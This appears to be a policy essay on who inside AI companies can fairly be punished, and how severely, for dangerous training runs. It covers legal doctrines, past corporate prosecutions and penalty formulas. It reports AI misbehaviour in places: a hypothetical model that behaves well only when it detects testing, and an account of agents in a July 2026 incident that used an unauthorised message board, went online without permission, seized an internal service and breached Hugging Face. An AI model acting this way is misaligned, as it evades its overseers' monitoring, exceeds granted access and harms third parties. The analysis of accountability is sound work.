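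A vague limit has some advantages, though. If the limit is precise, companies know exactly how close they can go. With a limit of 10²⁶ computing operations, a company can stop just below it and use better training methods to get a more dangerous model out of the same amount of computing. A vague limit makes cautious people stay well clear of it, which is good if crossing it might cause extinction. Criminal law already uses many vague words, including "substantial" and "unjustifiable", and large AI companies can afford good lawyers to interpret them.

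Legislators who want people to stay well below a legal limit can set the limit lower instead of leaving it vague. They can also let a regulator update it for future training runs, and let companies ask in advance whether a planned run is legal. A company that is told no and goes ahead has little ground to complain that it wasn't warned. Vague standards are more acceptable in licensing decisions, where the worst outcome for the company is a delay.

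### Following the rules as a defence

If following the regulator's rules were a full defence, nobody at a company that did everything required could go to prison, even if its model turned out to be very dangerous. Such a defence is attractive for the same reason that fair warning is. It would be unfair for a government to approve a training run and later jail people for carrying it out.

On the other hand, rules go out of date, and companies usually know more about their models than regulators do. A model might pass every test the law requires, even though the team lead has noticed that it behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested. If no rule covers this and compliance is a full defence, he could keep quiet and carry on without risking prosecution. But if compliance is no defence at all, he could never be sure that he had done enough.

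The best policy is probably to protect people who both follow the rules and tell the regulator about any serious danger they know of. If the team lead reports what he saw and the regulator lets the project continue, he shouldn't go to prison for that decision, because he gave officials a fair chance to stop the project. He would lose this protection if he hid what he saw, and the chief executive, who lied about the whole project, wouldn't qualify for it.

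The defence shouldn't cover compensation. If the model injures somebody, her medical bills are the same whether or not the company followed the rules.

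## Which people inside a company can fairly be held responsible

The engineer fixed the code, the team lead booked the computers and the chief executive approved the budget. None of them could have trained the banned model alone. A real company would also need hundreds of other people, including the recruiter who hired the engineer and whoever negotiated the electricity contract. If the training run was wrong, somebody should presumably answer for it, but almost everyone who worked on it did only a small part.

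### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government officials. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is responsible when it turns out badly. A group can do something terrible even though no member's share looks big enough to deserve much blame.

Sometimes the group has divided up the knowledge as well as the work. Suppose one researcher knows that the model behaves well only when somebody is testing it, and a colleague knows that nobody monitors it outside the tests. Either fact alone is a minor worry, but together they mean that the company is running a dangerous system unmonitored. Nobody at the company is reckless, because nobody knows both facts.

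Even a small share of an enormous risk can be large. The imaginary chief executive who put the chance of disaster at one in four was responsible for perhaps 20 million expected deaths. Dividing that number equally among 1,000 employees gives 20,000 each. But equal division is a crude measure, because the danger would barely change if one employee resigned.

Thompson would ask what each individual contributed, whether she knew what she was doing, and whether she was free to do otherwise. He doesn't think we should automatically blame whoever is at the top, since a minister or chief executive may have had no way of knowing what was happening several levels down. He also rejects blaming everybody collectively, because that treats the person who gave the order like the person who typed it up.

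This approach works well for the chief executive in the example, who lied to the regulator. It works badly when knowledge is divided among several people, because it may leave nobody to blame. Other writers and courts have tried to solve this problem by blaming the firm, the people who knowingly took part in the wrongdoing, or the people who had the power to stop it.

### Blaming the firm

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can be an agent in its own right, with views that differ from those of its members. This sounds mystical, but ordinary voting shows how it can happen. Suppose a company's policy is to stop a training run if the model is dangerous and the safeguards are too weak to contain it. Three managers vote:

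| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards too weak? | Should we stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager's views are consistent. Ben trusts the safeguards, and Carla thinks the model is harmless. But the company's official position, which none of the managers holds, is that the model is dangerous, the safeguards are too weak, and the run should still go on.

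List and Pettit think that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and weigh the options, and controls which one it chooses. A company with a board, a safety team and a procedure for stopping training runs can meet all three conditions. It could have noticed that its votes contradicted its policy, and it is reasonable to blame the company for using a procedure that did not take the contradiction into account.

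They think the company's guilt doesn't replace anyone else's. If Anna had hidden evidence from the other two, she would be to blame as well as the company. They worry that if we blamed only individuals, people could get away with things together that they would never get away with alone, as long as they organised themselves so that nobody was personally at fault.

A penalty on the company also unfairly punishes people like Anna, who voted to stop and may lose her bonus.

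### Blaming those who knowingly take part

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks that people can be responsible for what a group does even if their own part made no difference. In *Complicity* (2000) he discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand planes took part, so each crew could truthfully say that the city would have burned without its bombs. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, nobody in the planes would be responsible for burning Dresden, which is absurd. Kutz holds each airman accountable for what they all did together, because he intended to do his part in it.

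The engineer likewise intends to do her part in the training run, and on Kutz's view it matters little that the run would continue if she resigned. But whether a penalty is fair depends heavily on whether she knows what she is part of. The team lead has read the test results, so he or she is much easier to blame than the engineer, who has heard only rumours.

This test can spread blame very widely. The cook in the company canteen knows what the company does, and the engineers would get less done without the cook's meals, but imprisoning the cook would be absurd. One difference is that the cook would do the same work if the company made tractors, whereas the engineer's fixes serve only to get this model trained. In criminal law, the Model Penal Code requires an accomplice to act with the purpose of promoting the crime, so knowing that a criminal will find your help useful isn't enough.

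Kutz also allows for responses much milder than prison. Someone who played a minor part in a wrong may owe the victims an apology or some money, or may simply have a duty to stop.

### "If I leave, someone else will do it"

The engineer can also reply that if she resigns, the company will hire one of the thirty people who applied for her job and finish the model a week late at most.

This is often true as a claim about what she causes, and anyone deciding whether to quit should take it seriously. But when the stakes are this high, even a very replaceable person can make a significant difference on average. Suppose again that the training run carries eight million expected deaths, and that her resignation has a one in ten thousand chance of stopping it for good. Then her staying adds 800 expected deaths, even though her quitting would almost certainly change nothing. These numbers are invented,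 and they don't account for rivals who might build the model anyway.

The claim is also less true of people who are hard to replace. A company can replace an average programmer fairly easily, but it may not be able to replace the only researcher who understands how to keep the training run stable.

An engineer who takes part in a wrong is not excused because someone else would have taken the job. A hired killer is still guilty of murder if his client had another killer waiting, even though the victim would have died that evening anyway. If the excuse worked for the engineer, it would work for all thirty applicants, so the company could hire them all to train a banned model and none of them would have done anything wrong.

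Someone who stays in order to make things better is in a different position. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but could get a job developing them. If he refuses, a more eager man will take the job and advance the research faster. Williams argued that it should matter to George that *he* would be the one doing the work. But if George takes the job and deliberately works slowly, the world is safer as a result, and it would be perverse to punish him for it.

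The keen chemist can claim to have had George's motives, so courts should look at what people did once they had the job. An engineer has some evidence that she stayed for a good reason if she wrote to the regulator or refused to disable a safety check, but none if she did exactly what her replacement would have done.

### Blaming those who could have stopped it

The chief executive could have ended the training run with one email. Very few people at the company had that power, so a test based on power avoids dividing responsibility into thousands of tiny shares. American food law has used such a test for decades, under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1975 decision in *United States v. Park*.

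John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about unsanitary conditions at a Philadelphia warehouse. The next year its inspectors spent 12 days at a Baltimore warehouse and found rodents, and the agency wrote to him again. Park consulted his vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. When the inspectors went back in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents were still contaminating the food.

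The government charged both Acme and Park. Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial, where he said he had relied on dependable subordinates and couldn't have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. An appeals court threw out the conviction, but the Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three.

The Court held that prosecutors must show that an executive's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They don't have to show that he took part in the violation or knew about it. He can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. Park could hardly claim that, and he had already been warned in the letter about Philadelphia that his system of delegation wasn't working.

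Justice Potter Stewart dissented. He agreed that people who run food companies owe the public a high standard of care, but he thought prosecutors had to prove at least negligence, and the trial judge never told the jury this. The judge had asked jurors to decide whether Park had a position of authority and responsibility in the situation. Stewart objected that this let them convict Park for holding his job, whether or not he had done it badly.

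The responsible corporate officer doctrine punishes executives for failing to act, so it applies even to those who did nothing wrongful themselves. Shoppers can't inspect a warehouse, so they depend on the few people who can order someone to clean it. Those people chose the job and are well paid for it. If delegating the problem were always a defence, executives could best protect themselves by delegating everything and asking no questions.

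This argument applies to AI companies at least as well as to supermarkets, since nobody outside the company can inspect a model before it is built. But Stewart was right that fault should matter, and it matters more as the penalty gets harsher. Fining a president $250 for missing a rat infestation is at most a small injustice, but a twenty-year prison sentence for a chief executive who took every reasonable precaution would be a grave one.

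The doctrine has sent people to prison. In 2010 eggs from Quality Egg, an Iowa company, caused a large salmonella outbreak. The owner, Austin DeCoster, and his son Peter, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and a judge sentenced each to three months. Prosecutors didn't claim that either man knew the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, but it cited the men's own careless safety practices, and carelessness is close to what Stewart wanted prosecutors to prove.

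### Three prosecutions

James Liang, an engineer at Volkswagen, helped design software that detected emissions tests on diesel cars and made the cars run cleanly only during them. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and cooperated with the investigation. A judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine, more than the prosecutors had asked for. His lawyer presented him as a loyal employee rather than the mastermind.

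Liang's conviction was fair by the test of knowing participation, because he knew what the software was for. But he had much less power to stop the fraud than the people above him. American prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, who denies wrongdoing. He stayed in Germany, which doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. A trial that began there in 2024 stopped within weeks because of his health. In 2025 a German court convicted four other former managers and engineers and sent two to prison.

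Don Blankenship ran Massey Energy, the owner of the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. Prosecutors showed that he had received daily reports of safety violations. A jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of the more serious charges of making false statements to investors and regulators. The judge gave him the maximum sentence, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. Two of his subordinates, who had less power to make the mines safer, got longer prison sentences. A mine superintendent at Upper Big Branch got 21 months, and the head of a Massey subsidiary got 42.

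Rafaela Vasquez was the backup driver of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. Federal investigators said the crash happened because she wasn't watching the road. But they also found that Uber's software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

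Vasquez was in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system she barely controlled fails, and this protects the system and the company behind it. Vasquez did do something wrong, so she wasn't merely a scapegoat, but it is hard to believe that she was the only person involved who deserved a criminal record.

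Three cases prove little about prosecutions in general, but they suggest that evidence matters at least as much as power in determining who is prosecuted. Liang had worked on the software, and a camera inside the car had filmed Vasquez looking down. An executive who sets a budget and a deadline leaves much less evidence to show a jury.

### The person or the firm

In *Giorgos Tsetis*, an opinion article for Fortune, Tsetis (2026) argues for holding individuals responsible. Tsetis co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements and now invests in AI developers, including Anthropic and xAI. He says that fines on rich companies are "just another line item", while AI leaders stand to make billions from decisions that could endanger everybody else. He writes that when he was personally responsible for his products, he worried about dangers that weren't on any checklist and made sure problems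 reached him early.

Tsetis offers one founder's experience, which is weak evidence of how executives in general behave. But he argues against his own financial interest, or at least against the apparent interest of companies he partly owns. His proposal is also fairly modest. He would penalise leaders for knowingly releasing a system that poses serious risks, ignoring or underfunding their safety teams, or hiding problems from regulators and the public, but not for every failure.

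The case for making the firm liable starts from the possibility that no leader can fairly be held responsible. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, points out that the law has traditionally made a company liable by finding a human who did wrong and attributing that wrong to the company. As AI systems act with less human involvement, there may be no such human, and the company would then escape liability too.

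A similar case arose in 1987, when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The sailor who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked on him, and the bridge had no light to show the captain whether the doors were shut. An official inquiry blamed sloppiness at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but to convict it they had to prove that a senior person was individually guilty, and the case collapsed.

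Petrin would ask whether the enterprise as a whole met an objective standard of care. He also notes that some American courts recognise "collective scienter", in which they combine what several employees separately knew or intended and treat it as the company's state of mind. This would cover a case where a researcher knows that the model misbehaves and a colleague knows that nobody is monitoring it.

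Adding up knowledge in this way seems fair when the company neglected a duty to bring the facts together. It seems less fair as proof that the company intended something, since it would be very strange to punish an intention that nobody had. Petrin himself thinks that harms with no human or corporate failure behind them are probably rare, because investigators can usually trace the harm to bad design, testing or supervision.

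Under two international treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for the damage from an accident even if it was not at fault, and victims generally can't sue anyone else. Lawyers call this *channelling*. If a supplier's faulty valve causes the accident, the operator still pays, and it can normally recover the money only if the contract says so or if the person responsible meant to cause the damage. Victims don't have to work out which contractor made the mistake, and the contractors don't each have to buy insurance against the same accident. The United States reaches a similar result differently, by having the operator's insurance cover whoever turns out to be liable.

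The Future of Life Institute's bill applies part of this idea by making frontier developers, and nobody further down the supply chain, pay for catastrophes. A strict channelling rule would protect all the firms that sell chips, data and computing to AI developers. The drawback is that a careless supplier may pay nothing, so it has less reason to be careful.

Channelling shifts responsibility for compensation but not criminal blame. In 1999 workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, mixed uranium in a forbidden way and set off a chain reaction that killed two of them. Japanese law made the plant's operator, JCO, responsible for compensation. A court also convicted six employees of negligence, including one who had been exposed to the radiation himself, and gave them suspended sentences.

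A legislature can hold both the firm and individuals responsible. The firm can pay compensation whoever was at fault, but a penalty on an individual needs evidence of what that person did, knew and could have prevented. When the fault lies in how the company was organised, only a penalty on the firm is fair.

### Who was responsible for the Hugging Face incident?

OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and its own account divides the relevant knowledge among several groups of people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give these dates:

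- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to a test of the agents' hacking abilities and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** After another alert, responders found that agents had seized control of an internal service. OpenAI took it offline and tightened its controls. The leaders in charge of the response didn't realise that the message board existed or why it mattered.
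- **7 July:** The hacking tests resumed.
- **11–13 July:** Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face.

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to this kind of description. They think that investigators should start with what managers decided, and that an inquiry into why the model misbehaved risks giving the company a defence. This is good advice, because a company can be to blame for harm that no human directed, as a zoo can be when its tiger injures someone.

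Nguyen and colleagues claim more than the public evidence supports. They say that OpenAI ignored the warning signs in May and overrode the alert in June, which suggests that somebody understood the danger and dismissed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more cautiously that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have led it to respond earlier. The difference matters little when deciding whether to blame the company, but it matters a great deal for individuals, because someone who missed a danger may be negligent, while someone who saw it and carried on may be reckless.

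According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* in The New York Times, two employees emailed top OpenAI executives months before the breach to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wasn't closely involved. OpenAI says it takes all security concerns seriously.

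No outsider has publicly confirmed who knew what. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied how the agents behaved. Their job did not include assessing OpenAI's own investigation or confirming its account, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Prosecutors can demand much more information, and Alabama's attorney general has already subpoenaed the company.

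Suppose, for the sake of argument, that it was wrong to resume the tests on 7 July, and that a rule like the one in *Park* applied to AI companies, which it currently doesn't. The firm is easy to blame. Its staff had seen the message board in May and again in June, and its leaders restarted the tests in July without knowing what it meant. A company that tests hacking agents ought to make sure that such facts reach the people who decide whether to carry on. The individuals are harder, and since OpenAI hasn't said who made each decision, the people in this table are types:

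| Person | Did she knowingly take part in the wrong? | Could she have stopped it? | Would a *Park* rule reach her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who read the warnings and put the release date first | Yes, if the warnings covered these tests | Yes | Yes |
| The lead of the team that saw the activity in May | Only if the team also helped to run the July tests | Perhaps, by raising the alarm | Only if she had authority over the tests |
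| An engineer on call on 27 June | Partly; she knew about the message board but not what would follow | She could have advised stopping | Probably not |
| A safety researcher who warned the executives | She may have worked on the tests, but she objected to how the company ran them | No | No |
| An outside investor | No | Only with a board seat or a lot of votes | No |

The executive is the most promising target, but a fair penalty would depend on which warnings he had received by email. A general complaint that monitoring is poor is much weaker evidence of recklessness than a message saying that agents have already been on the internet without permission. Under a *Park* rule, a chief executive couldn't defend himself just by saying that he left security to others, since Park had delegated too. A better defense would be that he had set up a sensible system and nobody had warned him it was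 failing.

The team lead's responsibility depends on what she did next. If she told the security staff in May and they forgot to tell anyone else, she did her job. If she kept it to herself because reporting it would have delayed her own project, she deserves a good deal of blame, even though she had no part in the July tests. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear which happened.

The engineer on call is most likely to end up in a moral crumple zone. Prosecutors find evidence like a date, an alert and a piece of bad advice easy to use. But other people designed the tests and decided how closely to watch them, and OpenAI now says it will clarify who has the right to pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves. If that was unclear in June, it would be unfair to hold her responsible for letting the agents continue. Retraining her seems like an appropriate response.

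Kutz's test gives an awkward result for the safety researcher. She may have contributed more than almost anyone to the model tests, since their purpose was to find out how dangerous the models were. But taking part in the tests isn't the same as helping to run them carelessly, which she tried to prevent. Punishing her would be unjust and foolish, because the next researcher would learn not to put her worries in an email. Nguyen and colleagues report that OpenAI later fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, so people in this position may lose their jobs even if no court ever blames them.

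The investor knew in general terms that AI is risky when she put up money, but that isn't enough to make her an accomplice to a particular decision in July. Tsetis is right that investors like him help make AI innovation possible, but so does the electricity company, and that alone doesn't make either responsible for the decision. The fair way to penalize investors is through the firm. If OpenAI has to pay Hugging Face, its investors' shares lose value, and nobody has to pretend that the investors knew about the message board. An investor who sits on the board and votes to cut the safety team's budget is different, because she is acting as a director.

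Much of the uncertainty about these five people comes from not knowing who was allowed to stop the tests. A legislature could require companies to decide that in advance. Since 2016, British banks have had to tell their regulators which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise her only if they show that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This is close to the standard Justice Stewart wanted in *Park*. A similar rule for AI companies would require them to name the person who could halt a dangerous test before it began, so the engineer on call would know whom to contact.

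## How large a penalty may be

A court that finds the chief executive to blame for the banned training run must still choose a penalty, which could range from the $50 per count that John Park was fined over the rats in his warehouse to decades in prison. Economists would base the penalty on how much harm people should expect from the offence and how often the authorities catch offenders. Philosophers who care about desert would base it on how bad the offence was and how far the executive was at fault, and could arrive at a penalty millions of times larger or smaller.

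### The economic formula

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker argued that lawbreakers should expect to pay for the harm they cause. If dumping a barrel of waste in a river does $1,000 of damage and the police catch every dumper, the fine should be $1,000. If they catch only one dumper in four, a $1,000 fine costs dumpers an average of $250 a barrel, so the fine should be $4,000. In general:

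fine = expected harm ÷ detection probability

Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* applies this formula, which it credits to the economist Robin Hanson, to human extinction. American government agencies value a life at between about $7 million and $14 million, and the site uses $10 million. For a project with a one in a million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, the expected harm is:

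$10 million × 8.2 billion × 1/1,000,000 = $82 billion

The site's table leaves out the division. If the authorities catch half of all offenders, the fine should be $164 billion. Split equally among a staff of 1,000, that is $164 million each, for the canteen cook as well as the engineer.

Some of the assumptions matter much more than others:

| What changes | Total fine | Fine per employee |
|---|---|---|
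| Nothing | $164 billion | $164 million |
| A life is worth $7 million | $115 billion | $115 million |
| A life is worth $14 million | $230 billion | $230 million |
| The authorities catch 10% of offenders | $820 billion | $820 million |
| The chance of extinction is one in a thousand | $164 trillion | $164 billion |
| The chance of extinction is one in a billion | $164 million | $164,000 |
| 100 future people count for each person alive | $16.6 trillion | $16.6 billion |

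The size of the penalty under the formula depends only slightly on the value assigned to a life and very heavily on the chance of extinction, which is the number experts disagree about most. A judge who used the formula would therefore have to decide how likely AI is to cause extinction before imposing a fine.

The value of a life also wasn't designed to measure the loss of everybody, because economists estimate it from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 workers would each give up $100 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Applying that figure to everyone alive gives $82 quadrillion, roughly 700 times what the world economy produces in a year.

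The site's figures explicitly exclude future generations. Counting them could multiply the fine by a hundred, as in the table, or by a million if humanity would otherwise last a very long time. Philosophers disagree about whether it is bad for people never to exist, and it would be strange for the engineer's fine to depend on who is right. Leaving future people out is the safer choice for a court, especially since the fines are already impossible to pay.

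Splitting the fine equally is hard to defend, even on economic grounds. Becker wanted people to take account of the harm they cause, so each person should pay for the difference her own conduct makes. If the engineer's resignation had a one in ten thousand chance of stopping the run, her part of the expected harm is $8.2 million and her fine is $16.4 million. The chief executive could have stopped the run with one email, so he would owe the full $164 billion.

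A deeper problem with using this formula to enforce a ban is that a fine equal to the harm works like a price. If the company expected to make $200 billion from the model, it could pay $164 billion and carry on. On Becker's theory this would be acceptable, because the benefit was larger than the harm. But people who want a ban don't want to sell permission to break it, so they need a fine larger than the offender's *gain*, after allowing for the chance that the offender goes unpunished.

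That fine can be much smaller. Suppose the engineer earns $300,000 a year more than she would in her next-best job, and the authorities catch half of all offenders. A fine of slightly more than $600,000 for each year of work would leave her financially worse off, on average, than if she had taken the other job.

### A million dollars a day

Extinction Bounties abandons the formula for similar reasons. It says the resulting fines are far too large to impose on people or even on entire companies, and that much smaller fines would be enough. Its example is a gifted teenager who is choosing a career and knows that developing new frontier models carries a $1 million fine. The paper argues that she would choose other work because she has many other options, even though the formula would set the fine at $82 billion.

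This is plausible for the teenager, but much less so for a founder whose shares might be worth billions. According to the site, somebody might pay $1 million for months of secret work. It proposes letting the people who collect the fines name the date of the offence, so that they can file again if the laboratory stays open. In what the site calls the extreme case, the fine would be $1 million per person per day.

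For a staff of 1,000, that is $1 billion a day. After 164 days the company and its staff would owe $164 billion, far more than the sum the site describes as too large. The proposal presumably assumes that any laboratory would close long before then.

A flat daily fine also falls hardest on the wrong people. An engineer with $2 million in savings would be bankrupt in two days, while a chief executive with $5 billion could pay the fine for more than 13 years.

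Daily fines have a precedent in Senator Hawley's earlier AI bill, which would make developers submit their most powerful models for federal testing. The bill carries fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). But the fine applies to the whole company, so for a company with 1,000 staff it comes to at least $1,000 a day per person.

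American nuclear law already allows daily fines for individuals. Under the U.S. Code's *Violation of specific sections*, a director, officer or employee of a firm that builds certain nuclear facilities, or supplies their components, can be fined up to $25,000 for each day of a knowing and wilful violation. The violation must have seriously impaired a basic component, or been capable of doing so if nobody had noticed it. Congress was therefore willing to fine ordinary employees for creating a danger, but the maximum is a fortieth of the rate on the website.

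### People who cannot pay

A fine can't take more than someone has. If an engineer has $2 million, a $3 million fine and a $164 million fine have the same effect on her, unless the law adds another penalty for the part she can't pay.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident to the maximum insurance available to it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that this cap limits the industry's liability but not the harm. Even without a legal cap, an AI company's staff could not pay in full for harm that exceeded their savings.

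Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* suggests ordinary jail as the fallback. The offender would first lose her job, her house and everything else the authorities could sell. It argues that offenders could often work remotely from jail to pay off the rest of the bounty, and that they might prefer this to 20 years away from their profession. It finds no decisive argument for or against requiring everyone in the field to buy insurance, which would reduce the number who can't pay.

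The threat of jail would frighten someone who has no money left to lose, but jailing people who cannot pay a fine would punish them more harshly than rich people who did the same thing. If the engineer and a rich colleague did exactly the same thing, she would go to prison while he would pay and go home.

American constitutional law also limits imprisonment for unpaid fines. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), a man on probation lost his job and couldn't pay his fine, so a court sent him to prison. The Supreme Court held that a court may not do this to someone who has made a genuine effort to pay, unless no alternative punishment would be adequate. Almost everybody fined $164 million would be in Bearden's position. Legislators would be more honest if they set a prison term for the offence than if they set a fine that nobody can pay and imprisoned people for not paying it.

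Finland has a better system for crimes that deserve a fine. A court there sets the number of "day fines" by how serious the offence is, and the size of each by what the offender earns. If the engineer and the rich colleague each got 100 day fines, the colleague would pay far more, but the burden on each would be roughly the same.

### The desert view

The legal philosopher Andrew von Hirsch would reject Becker's formula even if everybody could pay. On his view, punishment expresses blame, so a harsher punishment expresses more blame, and it is unjust to blame people more than they deserve. How much they deserve depends on how harmful their conduct was, or was likely to be, and how much they were at fault. A killer who planned the murder deserves more blame than a careless driver who killed someone, although the harm is the same.

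Von Hirsch also thought that people who commit equally serious crimes should get equally severe penalties. Becker's formula violates this. Suppose two team leads run equally dangerous projects and each one's share of the expected harm is $82 million. Inspectors visit the first lead's laboratory every week, so they have a 90% chance of catching her, and she owes about $91 million. The second lead works in a state whose regulator has no staff, so the chance of catching him is 10%, and he owes $820 million, nine times as much.

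An economist could reply that people who are hard to catch have often hidden what they did, which makes the offence worse. That is true of the chief executive, who lied to the regulator, but it would be simpler and fairer to punish the lie itself.

A serious weakness of the desert view is that it doesn't set exact penalties. It implies that the chief executive should be punished more than the team lead, but it doesn't settle whether they should get ten years and five or two years and one. Von Hirsch admitted that societies have to fix the overall level of punishment partly by convention. He preferred short prison sentences, and in *Doing Justice* (1976) he proposed a maximum of five years for almost all crimes, with an exception for some murders.

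American judges apply a much weaker version of the same idea to fines. In 1998 the Supreme Court refused to let the government take $357,144 from Hosep Bajakajian, who had tried to carry that amount in cash onto a flight without declaring it. The Court said taking the full amount would be "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of his offence. The money was legal and he meant to repay a debt with it, so his only wrong was failing to report it. A prosecutor in an AI case could argue that the offence was far graver, but she would have to justify the size of the fine by how bad the conduct was, and a low chance of detection would be a poor justification.

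### A small share of an enormous risk

Someone who accepts the desert view might still think that everyone at the laboratory deserves a terrible punishment, because extinction is so bad. A one in a million chance of killing 8.2 billion people gives 8,200 expected deaths. But each person faced only a one in a million chance of dying, about the same as an American's risk on a car trip of a couple of hundred miles.

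Tiny risks to many people can add up to a grave wrong. Suppose a factory manager learns that one of the million bottles of aspirin in his warehouse contains a lethal poison. He doesn't know which, and he ships them all. He has done something awful, and each customer's one in a million chance of getting the poisoned bottle is no defence.

The training run will almost certainly kill nobody, while the aspirin will almost certainly kill one person, but this doesn't seem to make the run less serious. Each member of the public faces the same risk as each customer, and the laboratory exposes many more people to it. It does matter that the manager *knows* one bottle is poisoned, whereas nobody knows that the chance of extinction is one in a million. The true chance could be a thousand times higher or lower.

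If the engineer's resignation had a one in ten thousand chance of stopping the run, her staying added a one in ten billion chance of extinction, or about 0.8 expected deaths. That is around a hundred times the danger an average American driver creates in a lifetime of driving.

Desert depends on culpability as well as harm, though. The engineer causes about as much expected harm as a murderer who kills one person, but the murderer means to kill, while she has heard some rumours and would be horrified if anyone died. Reckless people generally deserve much less punishment than murderers, and it isn't clear that she was even reckless. The 0.8 figure is also the product of two invented estimates, which makes it a terrible basis for a prison sentence.

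A court should therefore start from how dangerous the evidence shows the project was, and then reduce the penalty for those who knew less or had less power. Someone who knew the test results and pushed ahead with a banned run did something as bad as the worst cases of reckless endangerment. Several years in prison would not be excessive for that person, but it would be for the engineer. Even the chief executive's penalty must have a limit, because nobody can serve 8,200 sentences, and a legal system that reserves its harshest punishment for people who have killed on purpose can't give him a harsher one.

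### Leaving something to lose

Imposing the maximum penalty for a lesser offence also creates a practical problem, because the law then has no heavier penalty to deter a worse one. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), the economist George Stigler pointed out that if the law cuts off a thief's hand for stealing five dollars, he may as well steal five thousand. Economists use the term *marginal deterrence* for deterring people from committing a worse offence.

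Suppose that training the banned model carries 20 years in prison, and so does releasing it. The threat may work very well before training starts. But once the chief executive has trained the model, he faces 20 years whether he deletes it or sells it to the public, and selling it would bring in money. The penalty would then no longer deter him from releasing the model, which is the more dangerous act.

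The obvious solution is to raise the penalty at each stage, for example from five years in prison for training the model to 12 for releasing it and 20 if it causes a disaster. The law could also reduce the penalty for someone who stops and tells the authorities. The Model Penal Code already does something like this for attempted crimes, by giving a defence to people who voluntarily and completely abandon the attempt.

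One objection to a low penalty for training is that the training run may be the most dangerous part, because a powerful enough model could escape before anyone releases it. Even if that calls for a high penalty, the chief executive should still have a reason to switch off the computers halfway through the run. Legislators can provide one by reducing the penalty if the run is stopped early, and can still make the penalty for finishing it as high as they like.

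Daily fines give an offender a reason to stop, because stopping prevents further fines. They no longer do so once she has no money left. If an engineer with $2 million is fined $1 million a day, then by the third day she gains nothing by quitting, unless quitting also keeps her out of jail.

The Sanders–Casar bill seems weak in this respect. According to Tom's Guide, it would forbid developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligent systems. The sponsors' summary gives the same 20-year maximum for violating this ban as for violating the pause on other advanced systems. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By most estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed that level in 2023. On this reading, someone who trained another GPT-4 during the pause would face the same maximum as someone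 who built a machine that could overthrow the government.

A maximum is only an upper limit, and a sensible judge would sentence these two people very differently. A prosecutor might also be able to charge training and distribution as separate crimes, so that the second adds to the penalty for the first. But people decide what to do before they reach court, and they could predict their penalties better from clear steps in the law than from the hope that a judge will be sensible.

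### The comparison with nuclear weapons

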